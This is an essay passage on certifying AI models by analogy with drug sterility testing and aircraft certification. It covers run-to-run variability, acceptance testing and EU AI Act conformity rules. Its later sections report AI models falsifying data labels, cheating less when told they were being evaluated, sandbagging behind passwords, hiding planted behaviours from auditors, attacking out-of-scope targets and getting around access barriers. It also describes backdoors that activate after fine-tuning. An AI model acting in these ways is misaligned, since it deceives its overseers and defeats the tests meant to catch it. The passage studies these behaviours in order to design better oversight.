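The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), the official collection of US drug standards, sets the minimum sample for sterility testing. For batches of more than 500 units, *USP 71 FAQs* gives the minimum as 2 percent of the batch or 20 units, whichever is less, so it is 20 for any batch of 1,000 or more. USP's *Sterility Tests* doubles the number if each unit contains too little for both of the required growth media.

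The chance that a random sample includes a contaminated unit is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, the same formula as for finding a rare bad run, where c is now the share of units contaminated and n is the number tested. The figures in the table are calculated for a test that always detects a contaminated unit.

| Share of units contaminated | Chance that 20 units reveal it | Units needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
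| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | about 3 million |

The last column assumes a very large batch. FDA's *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004) describes a 10,000-unit batch with 0.1 percent contamination, which has a 98 percent chance of passing a 20-unit test. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting the contamination, the manufacturer would have to destroy about 2,600 units, a quarter of the batch. In the Federal Register (2011), FDA states that there is no practical way to show that a whole lot is sterile without destroying every article in it. It concludes that assurance has to come mainly from validating the process, with testing as support.

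Process evidence can support much stronger claims because microbes die in a predictable way. FDA asks manufacturers to show a "sterility assurance level" of 10⁻⁶ or better for a sterilization process, which means at most a one-in-a-million chance that a unit still contains a living microbe. At a constant temperature, the expected number of survivors is roughly

N(t) = N(0) · 10^(−t/D)

where N(0) is the starting number, t is the time and D is the time needed to kill 90 percent of the microbes. If a vial starts with 100 microbes and D is one minute, eight minutes of heating reduces the expected number to one in a million.

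No test of finished vials could practically confirm that figure. The manufacturer instead measures D, places temperature sensors and samples of hardy microbes in the parts of the sterilizer that are hardest to heat, and extrapolates. The extrapolation can be wrong if its assumptions don't hold, for example if trapped air keeps steam from heating some of the vials properly.

When this evidence is strong enough, it can replace the sterility test, an arrangement called parametric release. FDA allows this only for drugs that the manufacturer sterilizes in their final sealed containers, where instruments directly measure the conditions that kill microbes. In aseptic processing, the manufacturer instead sterilizes the drug first and then fills the containers in a very clean environment. A brief lapse during filling could contaminate some units, and the available measurements reveal such lapses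 only indirectly. FDA therefore still requires the sterility test for these drugs, despite the test's weakness.

### When an accepted process fails

The FDA describes a company that repeatedly failed media fills, a test in which a company runs nutrient broth through its aseptic filling line in place of the drug and checks whether anything grows. The company failed even though it had passed the broth through a 0.2-micron sterilizing filter. Ordinary laboratory cultures and microscopy did not identify what was growing.

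Gene sequencing eventually identified the contaminant as *Acholeplasma laidlawii*, a bacterium without a cell wall that is small enough to pass through a 0.2-micron filter. It had come from the powder used to make the broth, not from the filling line. The company switched to a 0.1-micron filter for its broth and planned to buy broth that the supplier had already sterilized. FDA published the case but did not change its general requirements, and said it did not expect other companies to use the finer filter routinely.

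The media fill detected the problem, and no contaminated medicine reached patients. But the broth was contaminated even though the filter worked properly, because the filter was not designed to stop that organism. Proof that the company had followed its filtering procedure exactly would not have revealed the contamination. Similarly, safety training can leave a disposition in place if its examples never elicit it.

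A validated process can also yield defective products. *Revalidation*, a trade-press article, describes a manufacturer that had requalified its process but still found large numbers of particles in its products, and relied on visual inspection to remove the defective units. The FDA criticized this as "blind reliance", faulted the latest requalification study and objected that the company had not found where the particles came from. Under the agency's existing approach, removing bad units does not make up for a process that produces too many of them.

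### How training runs differ from drug batches

The most important difference is that drug makers better understand how their process determines the result. A manufacturer that sterilizes with steam can use the time and temperature to estimate how likely a microbe is to survive, but nobody can use a training recipe's data and settings to estimate how likely the finished model is to deceive its users. The usual measurements during training may not help either, since prediction error did not identify the good runs in Yang and Park's experiment.

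This seriously weakens the case for relying on process evidence about AI. When a property is hard to measure in the finished product, FDA advises manufacturers to control and monitor the process especially carefully. That approach might suit a model's hidden dispositions, provided the developer knows what to control. In this respect, training resembles aseptic processing more than steam sterilization, because the records show what the developer did but give only indirect evidence of the result. By FDA's reasoning, proof that a developer followed its recipe should not replace tests of the model.

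A drug maker can add to its evidence with every batch it sells, while an AI developer may carry out a full frontier recipe only once. Releasing a new model is therefore similar to concurrent release, which FDA treats as a rare exception but which would be the normal case for AI. A developer could still usefully adopt FDA's conditions by testing each model more thoroughly, monitoring it after release and preparing to withdraw it. The stakes of a single release may be higher for AI, because copies of one model can reach every user, whereas a bad drug batch reaches only some patients.

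Drug makers also keep the same equipment and procedure for long periods, so what they learned from earlier batches still applies. AI developers often revise the data, architecture and training methods for each new model. Under FDA's approach, such large changes could require new design and qualification work, and a developer that makes them for every model might never reach continued verification. It might progress further by validating a single training stage that it reuses, such as preference training from a fixed checkpoint.

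Safety tests are also harder to check than sterility tests. A laboratory can check a sterility test by adding a small, known number of microbes to a drug sample and seeing whether they grow. If they do, the test should detect similar microbes in other samples of the same drug. Researchers can also plant a disposition in a model and see whether a safety test finds it, but the test could still miss a natural disposition, which might have a different trigger. A capable model might also recognize the test and behave well only while it lasts, which microbes can't do. These problems weaken the batch-testing half of the analogy and make it hard for an inspector to state how sensitive a safety test is.

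In other ways, testing is easier for AI. It doesn't use up the model, and every exact copy has the same weights, so testing one copy is evidence about all of them. If a model misbehaves on 0.1 percent of prompts, about 3,000 randomly chosen prompts have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. An inspector can easily run that many, so the limit of 20 vials has no real counterpart here. But the calculation applies only to the kinds of prompts sampled, which may not include an attacker's jailbreak or a rare trigger.

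Despite these differences, there is still good reason to require both kinds of evidence for AI, but the balance should change. Drug regulators rely heavily on process evidence for sterility because they understand sterilization well and can test only a few units. AI developers understand training much less well, and inspectors can test a model far more extensively, so an AI certificate should rely more on tests of the individual model. Both kinds of evidence are weak for hidden dispositions, and adopting the drug industry's procedures would not fix that without better knowledge of how training produces such dispositions.

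## How aviation certifies the design, the factory and each aircraft

Aviation regulators certify procedures and products separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate, its manufacturer's quality system with a production certificate, and each individual aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. An AI inspector using this system would first have to decide whether a trained model is more like a design or an individual aircraft.

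### The three certificates

The main rules are in Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, published online as eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. As of June 2026, an applicant for a type certificate submits the type design, with test reports and calculations showing that it meets the airworthiness standards. The type design includes the drawings, the specifications, and the materials and manufacturing processes that determine the product's strength.

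Much of the evidence comes from prototypes. The applicant has to show that a prototype matches the design, and then normally can't change the prototype before the FAA tests it. For most aircraft, the flight tests include at least 150 hours to check reliability, or 300 hours if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine.

A production certificate lets a manufacturer make copies of the approved product. The law behind it, the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design organization certificates*, calls each copy "a duplicate". The certificate is based on evidence about the factory. The manufacturer needs a written quality system that controls its suppliers, processes, measuring equipment and defective parts, and the FAA can inspect all of it.

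The quality system must include a flight test of every aircraft, except those exported unassembled, and a functional test of every engine and propeller. These tests are less demanding than the original ones. For manufacturers that don't yet have a production certificate, Part 21 specifies what the flight test must cover, including whether the new aircraft has the same range and degree of control as the prototype.

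An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. If the manufacturer has a production certificate, a new aircraft qualifies "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect it. If the manufacturer doesn't have one, the FAA must inspect the aircraft first. For an imported aircraft, the country of manufacture must certify it under an agreement with the United States, and the FAA must reach the same finding itself. This import process is the closest match to an AI inspector judging a model trained in another state.

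The FAA can certify each new aircraft with little checking because aircraft built to the same drawings fly almost identically. An inspector of AI models could save as much effort only if training runs that follow the same recipe produced models about as similar to each other.

### Margins for variable materials

Two pieces of the same alloy can differ in strength even if both meet the specification. Designers therefore can't assume average strength, since about half of the material would be weaker. The rule for large airplanes, 14 CFR 25.613, sets the margin according to what would happen if a part broke. In the July 2026 text of eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, there are two levels:

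- If the failure of a single part would cost a component its structural integrity, at least 99 percent of the material must be as strong as the design assumes, with 95 percent confidence.
- If other parts could safely take over the load, the requirement is 90 percent of the material, again with 95 percent confidence.

The 95 percent allows for luck in the choice of test specimens. If strengths follow a bell curve, an engineer can calculate the highest strength that the design may assume as

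design strength = x̄ − k · s

where x̄ is the average strength of the specimens and s is their standard deviation. The factor k depends on the required share of the material and the number of specimens.

| Specimens tested | k for 99% of the material | k for 90% of the material |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 2.3 | 1.3 |

For example, suppose 30 specimens have an average strength of 500 units and a standard deviation of 10. The designer may assume a strength of 469 for a critical part and 482 for a part with backup. Testing more specimens or making the material more consistent raises both figures, which lets the manufacturer build lighter parts.

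The same rule has an exception called "premium selection". A designer may assume a higher strength if the manufacturer tests a specimen from each item before using it and confirms that the item is strong enough. These tests replace the statistical margin for the material as a whole.

### Processes that need close control

Another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Fabrication methods* (14 CFR 25.605, last amended in 1978), requires manufacturers to use methods that "produce a consistently sound structure". If a process such as gluing, spot welding or heat treating needs close control to achieve this, the manufacturer must follow an approved process specification. The manufacturer must also support each new fabrication method with a test program.

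The rule doesn't include a reason, but its examples suggest one. A weak glued joint can look like a strong one, and the surest way to measure a joint's strength is to break it. The manufacturer therefore tests which conditions, such as temperature, pressure and surface preparation, give strong joints, and then keeps to those conditions.

A training recipe resembles a process specification, but it can't set an acceptable range for the random seed. A manufacturer can set a range for curing temperature because nearby temperatures give similar joints. Seeds 42 and 43 are no more likely to produce similar runs than any other two seeds, so a good result from one seed doesn't show which others are safe.

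Different parts of the regulations cover airplane structures and engines. Ashforth notes in *Regulations for AM* that the engine standards contain no explicit process rule like 25.605. Part 21 still requires engine makers to control their processes, but that requirement did not prevent the following accident.

### A defective disk from an approved process

On October 28, 2016, a turbine disk burst in the right engine of American Airlines flight 383, a Boeing 767, as it accelerated for takeoff in Chicago. A 57-pound fragment cut through the wing and a fuel line, flew over the fuselage and landed in a warehouse more than half a mile away. The leaking fuel caught fire. Everyone escaped, but one passenger was seriously injured and 20 other people had minor injuries.

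The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the failure to a flaw inside the disk, a small region of coarse metal grains and oxide particles called a "discrete dirty white spot". These spots typically form when an electric arc remelts a block of alloy into a new ingot. A solid piece breaks off the edge, falls into the molten metal and gets trapped before it melts. Metallurgists generally accept that this happens occasionally even when the process is working as intended.

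The investigators reviewed the ingot's 1997 production records and found no deviation from the approved process. GE, which made the engine, compared those records with those of other ingots from the same period and found nothing to suggest that this ingot was more likely than the others to contain a white spot.

The inspections missed the flaw too. The supplier had made five ingots from the same batch of molten alloy. Its checks flagged possible defects in four of them, and it cut out the affected material. The checks found nothing in the fifth, which later failed. Another company inspected the forged disk with ultrasound and also passed it.

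Ultrasound works well on cracks and cavities because they reflect sound, but this flaw had no cavities. GE and the supplier later studied six white spots that ultrasound had detected. Five had cracks or cavities, and the sixth was inconclusive. This helps explain why ultrasound detected them, but the study can't show how many white spots ultrasound misses, because it included only detected ones.

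The disk worked for almost 11,000 flights, so a short engine test at the factory would not have exposed the problem. The NTSB estimated that cracks had been growing from the flaw for about 5,700 flights. They were therefore probably present in 2011, when mechanics last inspected the disk, about 3,000 flights before it failed. The inspections required then did not include ultrasound, which the NTSB thought would most likely have found the cracks.

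The main change was in how the disks are inspected in service. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; General Electric Company Turbofan Engines* (2018) required ultrasonic inspection of disks in this engine family, and in 2020 the FAA extended this to more disks. Suppliers had also improved their process. GE found fewer ultrasonic warnings in alloy made since 2000, so it focused its inspection program on older disks.

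Conformity records could not have identified the bad disk, because the approved process produced such flaws by chance. A similar failure in AI would be a training run that follows its recipe exactly but produces a model that passes every test and still has an unsafe disposition. Later inspection may help less with AI, because a model's weights don't change with use, whereas the flaw in the disk became easier to detect as cracks grew. Retesting a model would find something new only if the tests had improved or users had discovered new ways to make it misbehave.

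### Whether a model is a unit, a batch or a design

Copies of a finished model are simpler to certify than aircraft, because an inspector can use a hash to check that a copy has the same weights as the tested model. The certificate should also list the software and hardware that run the model, since these can affect its answers.

A new training run is harder to classify. There are three ways to treat the model it produces, and they require different amounts of inspection.

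| The new model is treated as | Role of the recipe | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|
| A unit | An approved design | Checks that the developer followed the recipe, then briefly compares the model with an approved one |
| A batch | An approved process | Checks that the developer followed the recipe, then runs the full set of safety tests |
| A design | Supporting evidence | Certifies the model from the beginning |

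A rerun with a new seed is most like a new unit when the developer starts from the same pretrained checkpoint and repeats only the supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models trained this way had nearly the same weaknesses, although their average refusal rates could differ by a few percentage points. A brief comparison with the approved model, similar to a production flight test, should detect a shift of that size. Testing the model as a new batch would mostly repeat earlier tests, and certifying it as a new design would be excessive.

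Soubki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can amplify a trait in some runs and not in others, which weakens the case for treating a rerun as a unit. It would be safer to treat each new run as a batch until replicates show that a recipe's reinforcement learning stage gives consistent results.

A fine-tuned successor is, in aviation terms, a design change rather than another unit or batch of the original recipe, because the developer has added a training stage. Under the US federal regulations (eCFR), a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness, and major otherwise. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the standards. A very extensive change needs a new type certificate.

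This approach depends on knowing which areas a change affects. An engineer who replaces a cabin light can usually explain why this doesn't weaken the wings. Developers can't reason about fine-tuning in the same way, since even training on arithmetic weakened refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiment. An inspector should therefore treat fine-tuning as a major change and repeat all the safety tests. The developer could still reuse some evidence, such as proof of what data went into pretraining.

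The evidence on jailbreaks doesn't support treating a new pretraining run under the same recipe like another aircraft built to an approved design. Separate runs differ in which jailbreaks work on them, so a brief comparison with the approved model could easily miss the new model's own weaknesses.

Treating this model as an entirely new design would be too strict, because many jailbreaks that work on one run also work on another, so evidence from earlier runs is still useful. Treating it as a new batch therefore seems best. The recipe stays approved, but the model goes through the full set of tests, including a fresh search for jailbreaks. Runs of larger models than those in the jailbreak experiment might be similar enough to treat as units of one design, but developers would need replicates at a relevant scale to show this.

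This conclusion applies only if the recipe is stable. Under Part 21, a design change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification are no longer valid. The same test would suit recipes. If a developer changes the data or training method so much that earlier replicates no longer predict the results, the next model is effectively a new design, even if the recipe keeps its name.

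The comparison with batches also shows why inspectors need records of each model's origin. After the accident, investigators could list all 36 parts made from the same batch of molten alloy, and GE inspected the eight that were still available. A more recent order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; General Electric Company Engines*, requires replacing disks made from metal powder that may contain iron. If inspectors find a flaw in a pretrained checkpoint, they will similarly need a list of every model built from it.

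### What carries over to AI

Inspectors could adopt aviation's practice of setting larger statistical margins where failure would do more harm. A model that acts with no human review or other safeguard against dangerous actions is like a part whose failure would bring down the structure, while one whose actions pass through reliable outside checks is more like a part with backup. But the checks have to be independent, because a monitor built from the same checkpoint may share the model's blind spots and so provide little backup.

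Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten runs of a recipe comply with an average of 6 percent of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the safety limit is 12 percent. Because higher scores are worse here, the margin is added to the average:

- Under the 99 percent rule, the bound is 6 + 4.0 × 2 = 14 percent, so the recipe fails.
- Under the 90 percent rule, it is 6 + 2.4 × 2 = 10.8 percent, so the recipe passes.

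The same recipe could therefore be acceptable for a model with strong outside checks but not for one without them. The calculation also gives developers a reason to make their results more consistent and to run more replicates.

The calculation assumes a bell curve, so it can still miss a small group of unsafe runs. The failed disk shows the same weakness in aviation testing. GE found that the alloy's hardness, chemistry and grain size met requirements away from the white spot, so tests of ordinary specimens would have revealed little about such a rare flaw.

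For properties that inspectors can measure well, such as how often a model complies with plain harmful requests, the premium selection exception is a cheaper alternative to replicates. Inspectors can test the finished model directly instead of relying on a margin for the whole recipe. This doesn't work for a hidden disposition that the tests can't detect, just as ultrasound tests of each disk did not reveal the white spot.

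In AI certification, approval of the recipe should also be separate from approval of each model. If one model fails its tests, the inspector can reject it without immediately withdrawing approval of the recipe, then investigate whether other runs are likely to have the same problem. A new pretraining run should not get a certificate "without further showing" just because its recipe is approved, since such runs vary too much. An exact copy of an approved model could get a certificate as soon as its hash matches, provided it runs on the approved software and hardware.

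## What testing the finished model can and cannot show

Runs that follow the same approved recipe can turn out differently, so the obvious remedy is to test every finished model. An inspector can then find a fault without seeing the training records, whether it came from an unlucky seed, bad data or a developer who secretly chose among many runs.

The argument for relying on such an acceptance test is that a model that behaved acceptably in the test will behave acceptably in use. This follows only if four premises hold:

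1. The model's answers are stable enough for a sample of them to represent the rest.
2. The tests cover the conditions in which people will use the model.
3. The model behaves under test as it does in use.
4. The tested weights are the ones the developer deploys.

An inspector can do much more to secure the first and last premises than the other two.

### Whether answers are stable

Many safety benchmarks give a model each harmful request only once. To test how much this matters, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each. The 20 attempts differed in random seed and temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Another language model labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

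Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests did not get the same label all 20 times. Many of these changes were only between a refusal and a hedged answer. When Larsen counted hedged answers as refusals, the average share across the four models fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Counting them as compliance instead lowered it to 17.8 percent.

Some of the remaining instability came from the grader, which occasionally gave different labels to identical responses. In the model Larsen studied most closely, requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than others, while all 15 requests about self-harm were stable. The headline figure therefore overstates how often these models respond inconsistently to clearly dangerous requests, but it is still a good reason not to trust a single response. Fraser and colleagues ran one benchmark five times on the same model and found that a lucky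 or unlucky result could change a researcher's interpretation.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, and more at high temperatures. For one model, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses in 92.5 percent of cases, and the majority of ten responses matched it in 97.8 percent. But the majority label is the wrong target for an inspector, because a model that refuses a dangerous request 18 times out of 20 is labeled a "refusal" even though a user can keep asking until it complies. For 69 percent of the cases in which a model ever complied, Larsen estimated that a user would need five attempts or fewer on average.

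A tester needs to run enough trials to see a bad behavior at least once. If the behavior occurs on average once in 10,000 independent trials, about 6,900 trials give an even chance of seeing it, and about 30,000 give a 95 percent chance. A test of 10,000 trials would still miss it 37 percent of the time. Behavior this rare can matter, because a model that handles ten million conversations a day would show it about 1,000 times a day.

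Grading errors also matter at this scale. A grader that misses a fifth of bad answers raises the number of trials needed to about 37,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, 30,000 trials will produce about 300 false alarms and only two or three real cases, so people will have to review the flagged answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an example of a rare behavior. Apollo Research put the model through a simulated research task 10,000 times, and it falsified data labels in 17 of them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. A test of 100 runs was enough to reveal the problem in Sol, but at Astra's rate, a test of that size would miss it 84 percent of the time.

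### Whether the tests cover the conditions of use

Running a test more times improves the estimate only for the conditions tested. Astra falsified labels about once in 590 runs when the prompts did not explain the harm inaccurate data would do. Apollo also ran it 20,000 times with prompts that did explain the harm, and saw no false labels. An inspector who had used only the prompts with the explanation could have concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that the model falsifies labels less than once in 6,600 runs.

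The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar effect in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Inspectors can vary the wording, language and tools in their tests, but they can't try everything. They also can't rely on a list of attacks that worked on an earlier run, since another run may have different weaknesses.

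Later training is a condition of use that ordinary tests leave out entirely. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still respond differently to the same training step. A very small network can illustrate the idea. Suppose that it multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂. The weights 1 and 1 give the same outputs as the weights 10 and 0.1. But a small training step changes the product of the weights roughly in proportion to

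w₁² + w₂²

which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The same training example therefore moves the second network about 50 times as far, and no test of inputs and outputs could have revealed the difference beforehand.

The researchers then trained two open language models to pass safety tests but misbehave after a single update on harmless data. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the smaller model responded safely 95.4 percent of the time before the update and 8.5 percent afterward. The same update barely affected the original version of the model. In a short version of the paper, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification must examine not only inputs and outputs but also the weights, the update rule or the model's behavior after an update.

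The paper leaves open whether ordinary training produces such fragile models. For now, the extreme case is mainly a warning about dishonest developers, and an inspector with reliable training records might be able to detect this kind of training. The result matters less if nobody will update the model after certification, but customers often fine-tune models, which can weaken safety even when nobody has planted a flaw.

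### Whether the model behaves the same under test

Recent models often recognize that they are being tested. Evaluators check for this by asking the model afterward, searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, and examining its activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer.

The results in the table come from three evaluators. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's results for Claude Opus. OpenAI's system card includes Apollo's results for Astra, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos.

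| Model | Sign of recognition | Rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Identifies the test when asked afterward | 45.5% | 12.5% (Opus 4.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentions the test without being asked | 2.3% | 11.0% (Opus 4.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions the test in its reasoning | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Activations link recognition to a choice | 43% | 35% (Mythos 5.1) |

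Astra's rate rose to 50.6 percent at its highest reasoning setting. The rates for different model families aren't comparable, because the evaluators used different tests.

The two results for Opus 4.6 show why counting remarks can mislead. The model became much better at identifying tests but mentioned them less often, so an inspector who only read its reasoning would have thought that recognition had declined. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its own tests and treats the count as a lower bound. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that activations suggested unspoken recognition in 6.5 percent of conversation turns, while the model mentioned a test in only 1.1 percent.

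A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives the clearest recent sign that it can, from a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable models. In one task that offered an obvious way to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covers a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Better evidence from Anthropic would help, but cheema argues that the company's system card gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction.

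Some evidence also suggests that recognizing a test can have little effect on a model's behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. On 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI based on past internal use, Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. When researchers excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 percent, although this couldn't exclude tasks that a model recognized as tests without saying so.

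Recognizing a test might even make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing real is at stake may act more carelessly than in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell how much this explained Astra's attacks, since the model often considered whether the exercise was simulated.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition could weaken a pass. Suppose that a model completes n trials without misbehaving, that it recognizes a share r of them as tests, and that it would never misbehave in those. Only the other trials are informative, so the 95 percent bound on its misbehavior rate in use becomes roughly

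p ≤ 3 / (n · (1 − r))

If a model misbehaves in none of 30,000 trials and recognizes none of them as tests, the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior is 1 in 10,000. The bound rises to 1 in 5,000 if the model recognizes half the trials, and to 1 in 1,000 if it recognizes 90 percent. Even these bounds are optimistic, because the model may be most likely to recognize the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave. If it recognizes all of those, the test gives no bound.

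The inspector can't use the rate at which the model's outputs mention being tested as r, since the true rate of recognition may be higher. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra's outputs mentioned being tested at a high rate and the testing period was only three days.

More realistic tests may reduce the problem. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test 9.6 percent of the time, far less than in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76 percent, so even these simulations were not fully convincing as real work.

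### Whether the tested weights are the ones deployed

The last premise is the easiest to verify, because an inspector can compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the deployed ones. But evaluators don't always test the final weights. Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. That version may have behaved almost identically to the released model, but Lu and colleagues showed that even an unrelated later training stage can weaken refusals.

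Models with matching weights can still behave differently, because behavior also depends on a model's instructions and outside safeguards. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks in which they could disclose data or make unauthorized purchases. Sol caused an unintended outcome of this kind in 8.0 percent of cases under OpenAI's standard policy on when to ask the user for approval, and in 18.8 percent without the policy. Astra's rates were much closer, at 3.0 percent with the policy and 3.4 percent without it. A certificate should therefore state which instructions and safeguards were in place during the tests.

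### How often stronger tests find known flaws

An inspector who samples a model repeatedly can calculate the detection rate from the number of trials and how often the behavior occurs, but the rate is zero if the test conditions never trigger the behavior. To measure the detection rate of other methods, researchers have to plant flaws in models and count how many an auditor finds, much as a laboratory adds known microbes to a sample to check a sterility test.

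In the largest such measurement, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. An AI auditor then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behavior. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

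The auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time when it could only chat with the target model. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another language model write many different opening passages for the target to continue. The continuations sometimes exposed what the target had learned in training. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

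These rates probably overstate the auditor's ability in some ways. It knew that each model had a planted behavior, and a real inspector with ten guesses wouldn't know which one was right. The experiment also included no unaltered models, so it can't show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm. On the other hand, the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model by current standards, and a stronger one might find more. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which three of four teams of human auditors found a hidden objective.

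Suppose that 5 percent of models have a hidden flaw and that audits never raise false alarms. If an audit that detects 58 percent of flawed models finds nothing, the chance that the model has a flaw falls from 5 to about 2.2 percent. If the audit detects only 22.2 percent of them, the chance falls to about 3.9 percent. Repeating the audit would help less if the same flawed models keep escaping detection.

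The main benefit of held-out tests, which a developer has not used in training, is that the model can't have been trained specifically to pass them. Their detection rate is unknown. OpenAI built one such test after Astra had finished training, to see whether the model would respect barriers such as denied access. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol, so the fault had become less frequent but remained. A new test can also miss faults if it focuses on the wrong behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 106 ready-made scenarios and gave their auditor access to the 50 transcripts that an automated tool had scored as most concerning and bizarre. The auditor's success rate fell slightly, to 30.9 percent, partly because it pursued the themes of those transcripts and missed other behaviors.

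Inspecting activations could in principle reveal what a model doesn't say, but no one knows a detection rate that applies to models in general. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered the rate by almost 4 points.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether such tools can detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They trained a model with 27 billion weights to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the symbol to identify when the model had recognized a test, then checked whether three kinds of tool could predict this recognition from earlier activations. None did so reliably, so an inspector can't yet use these tools to confirm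 that a model didn't recognize its safety tests.

Light further training works better against sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gave auditors five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. At first the auditors classified one of the five correctly and mislabelled all three normal models as sandbagging. Once they could train the models, they classified two correctly.

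Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The study included too few models to give a reliable detection rate, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to. Inspectors can still use the method to look for dangerous abilities, since it can reveal them whether or not the model was hiding them.

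An inspector could look for hidden misbehavior by copying the model, training the copy briefly on harmless data and repeating the safety tests. In Bakman and colleagues' experiment, training on general instructions exposed the planted jailbreak weakness in both models, even when the researchers hadn't used those instructions to plant it. Training on mathematics problems barely revealed it, and the smaller model still responded safely to 92.3 percent of requests on the same benchmark. An inspector would therefore have to try several kinds of data. No one knows how often this method would detect flaws that arise without anyone planting them.

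## What current AI rules examine: the procedure, the model or both

The European Union's AI rules call for records of how a developer made a model and tests of the result. They don't require the developer to repeat the training to see how much the results vary. Whether a second run of the same recipe counts as a new model depends on which rules apply, and for some products it is unclear.

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has one set of rules for AI systems in "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or supporting medical decisions. It has another for general-purpose models, which include large language models.

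### High-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) must complete a conformity assessment. Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, the provider checks its own system in most of the listed areas, including employment and education. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may check its own system only if it has applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, an independent assessor (a notified body) must examine the system. AI in products that already need approval, such as medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for that product.

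Under *Annex VII* of the EU AI Act, a notified body assessing a biometric system starts with the procedure. It examines the provider's quality management system, which covers design, development and testing, and then the system's technical documents. It can inspect the training data where relevant and ask for more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It gets access to the trained model's parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of checking.

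The assessment covers both the procedure and the product, but it relies heavily on documents. Assessors can't use records of the recipe to distinguish between two runs that followed it, and for most of the listed uses, no outside assessor has to test the finished system before it goes on sale.

*Annex VII* covers one kind of retraining. If a system fails its assessment because of its training data, the provider must retrain it and apply for an assessment of the new model. But this rule applies to retraining on corrected data, not to repeating an approved recipe.

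### When a change requires a new assessment

An approved high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

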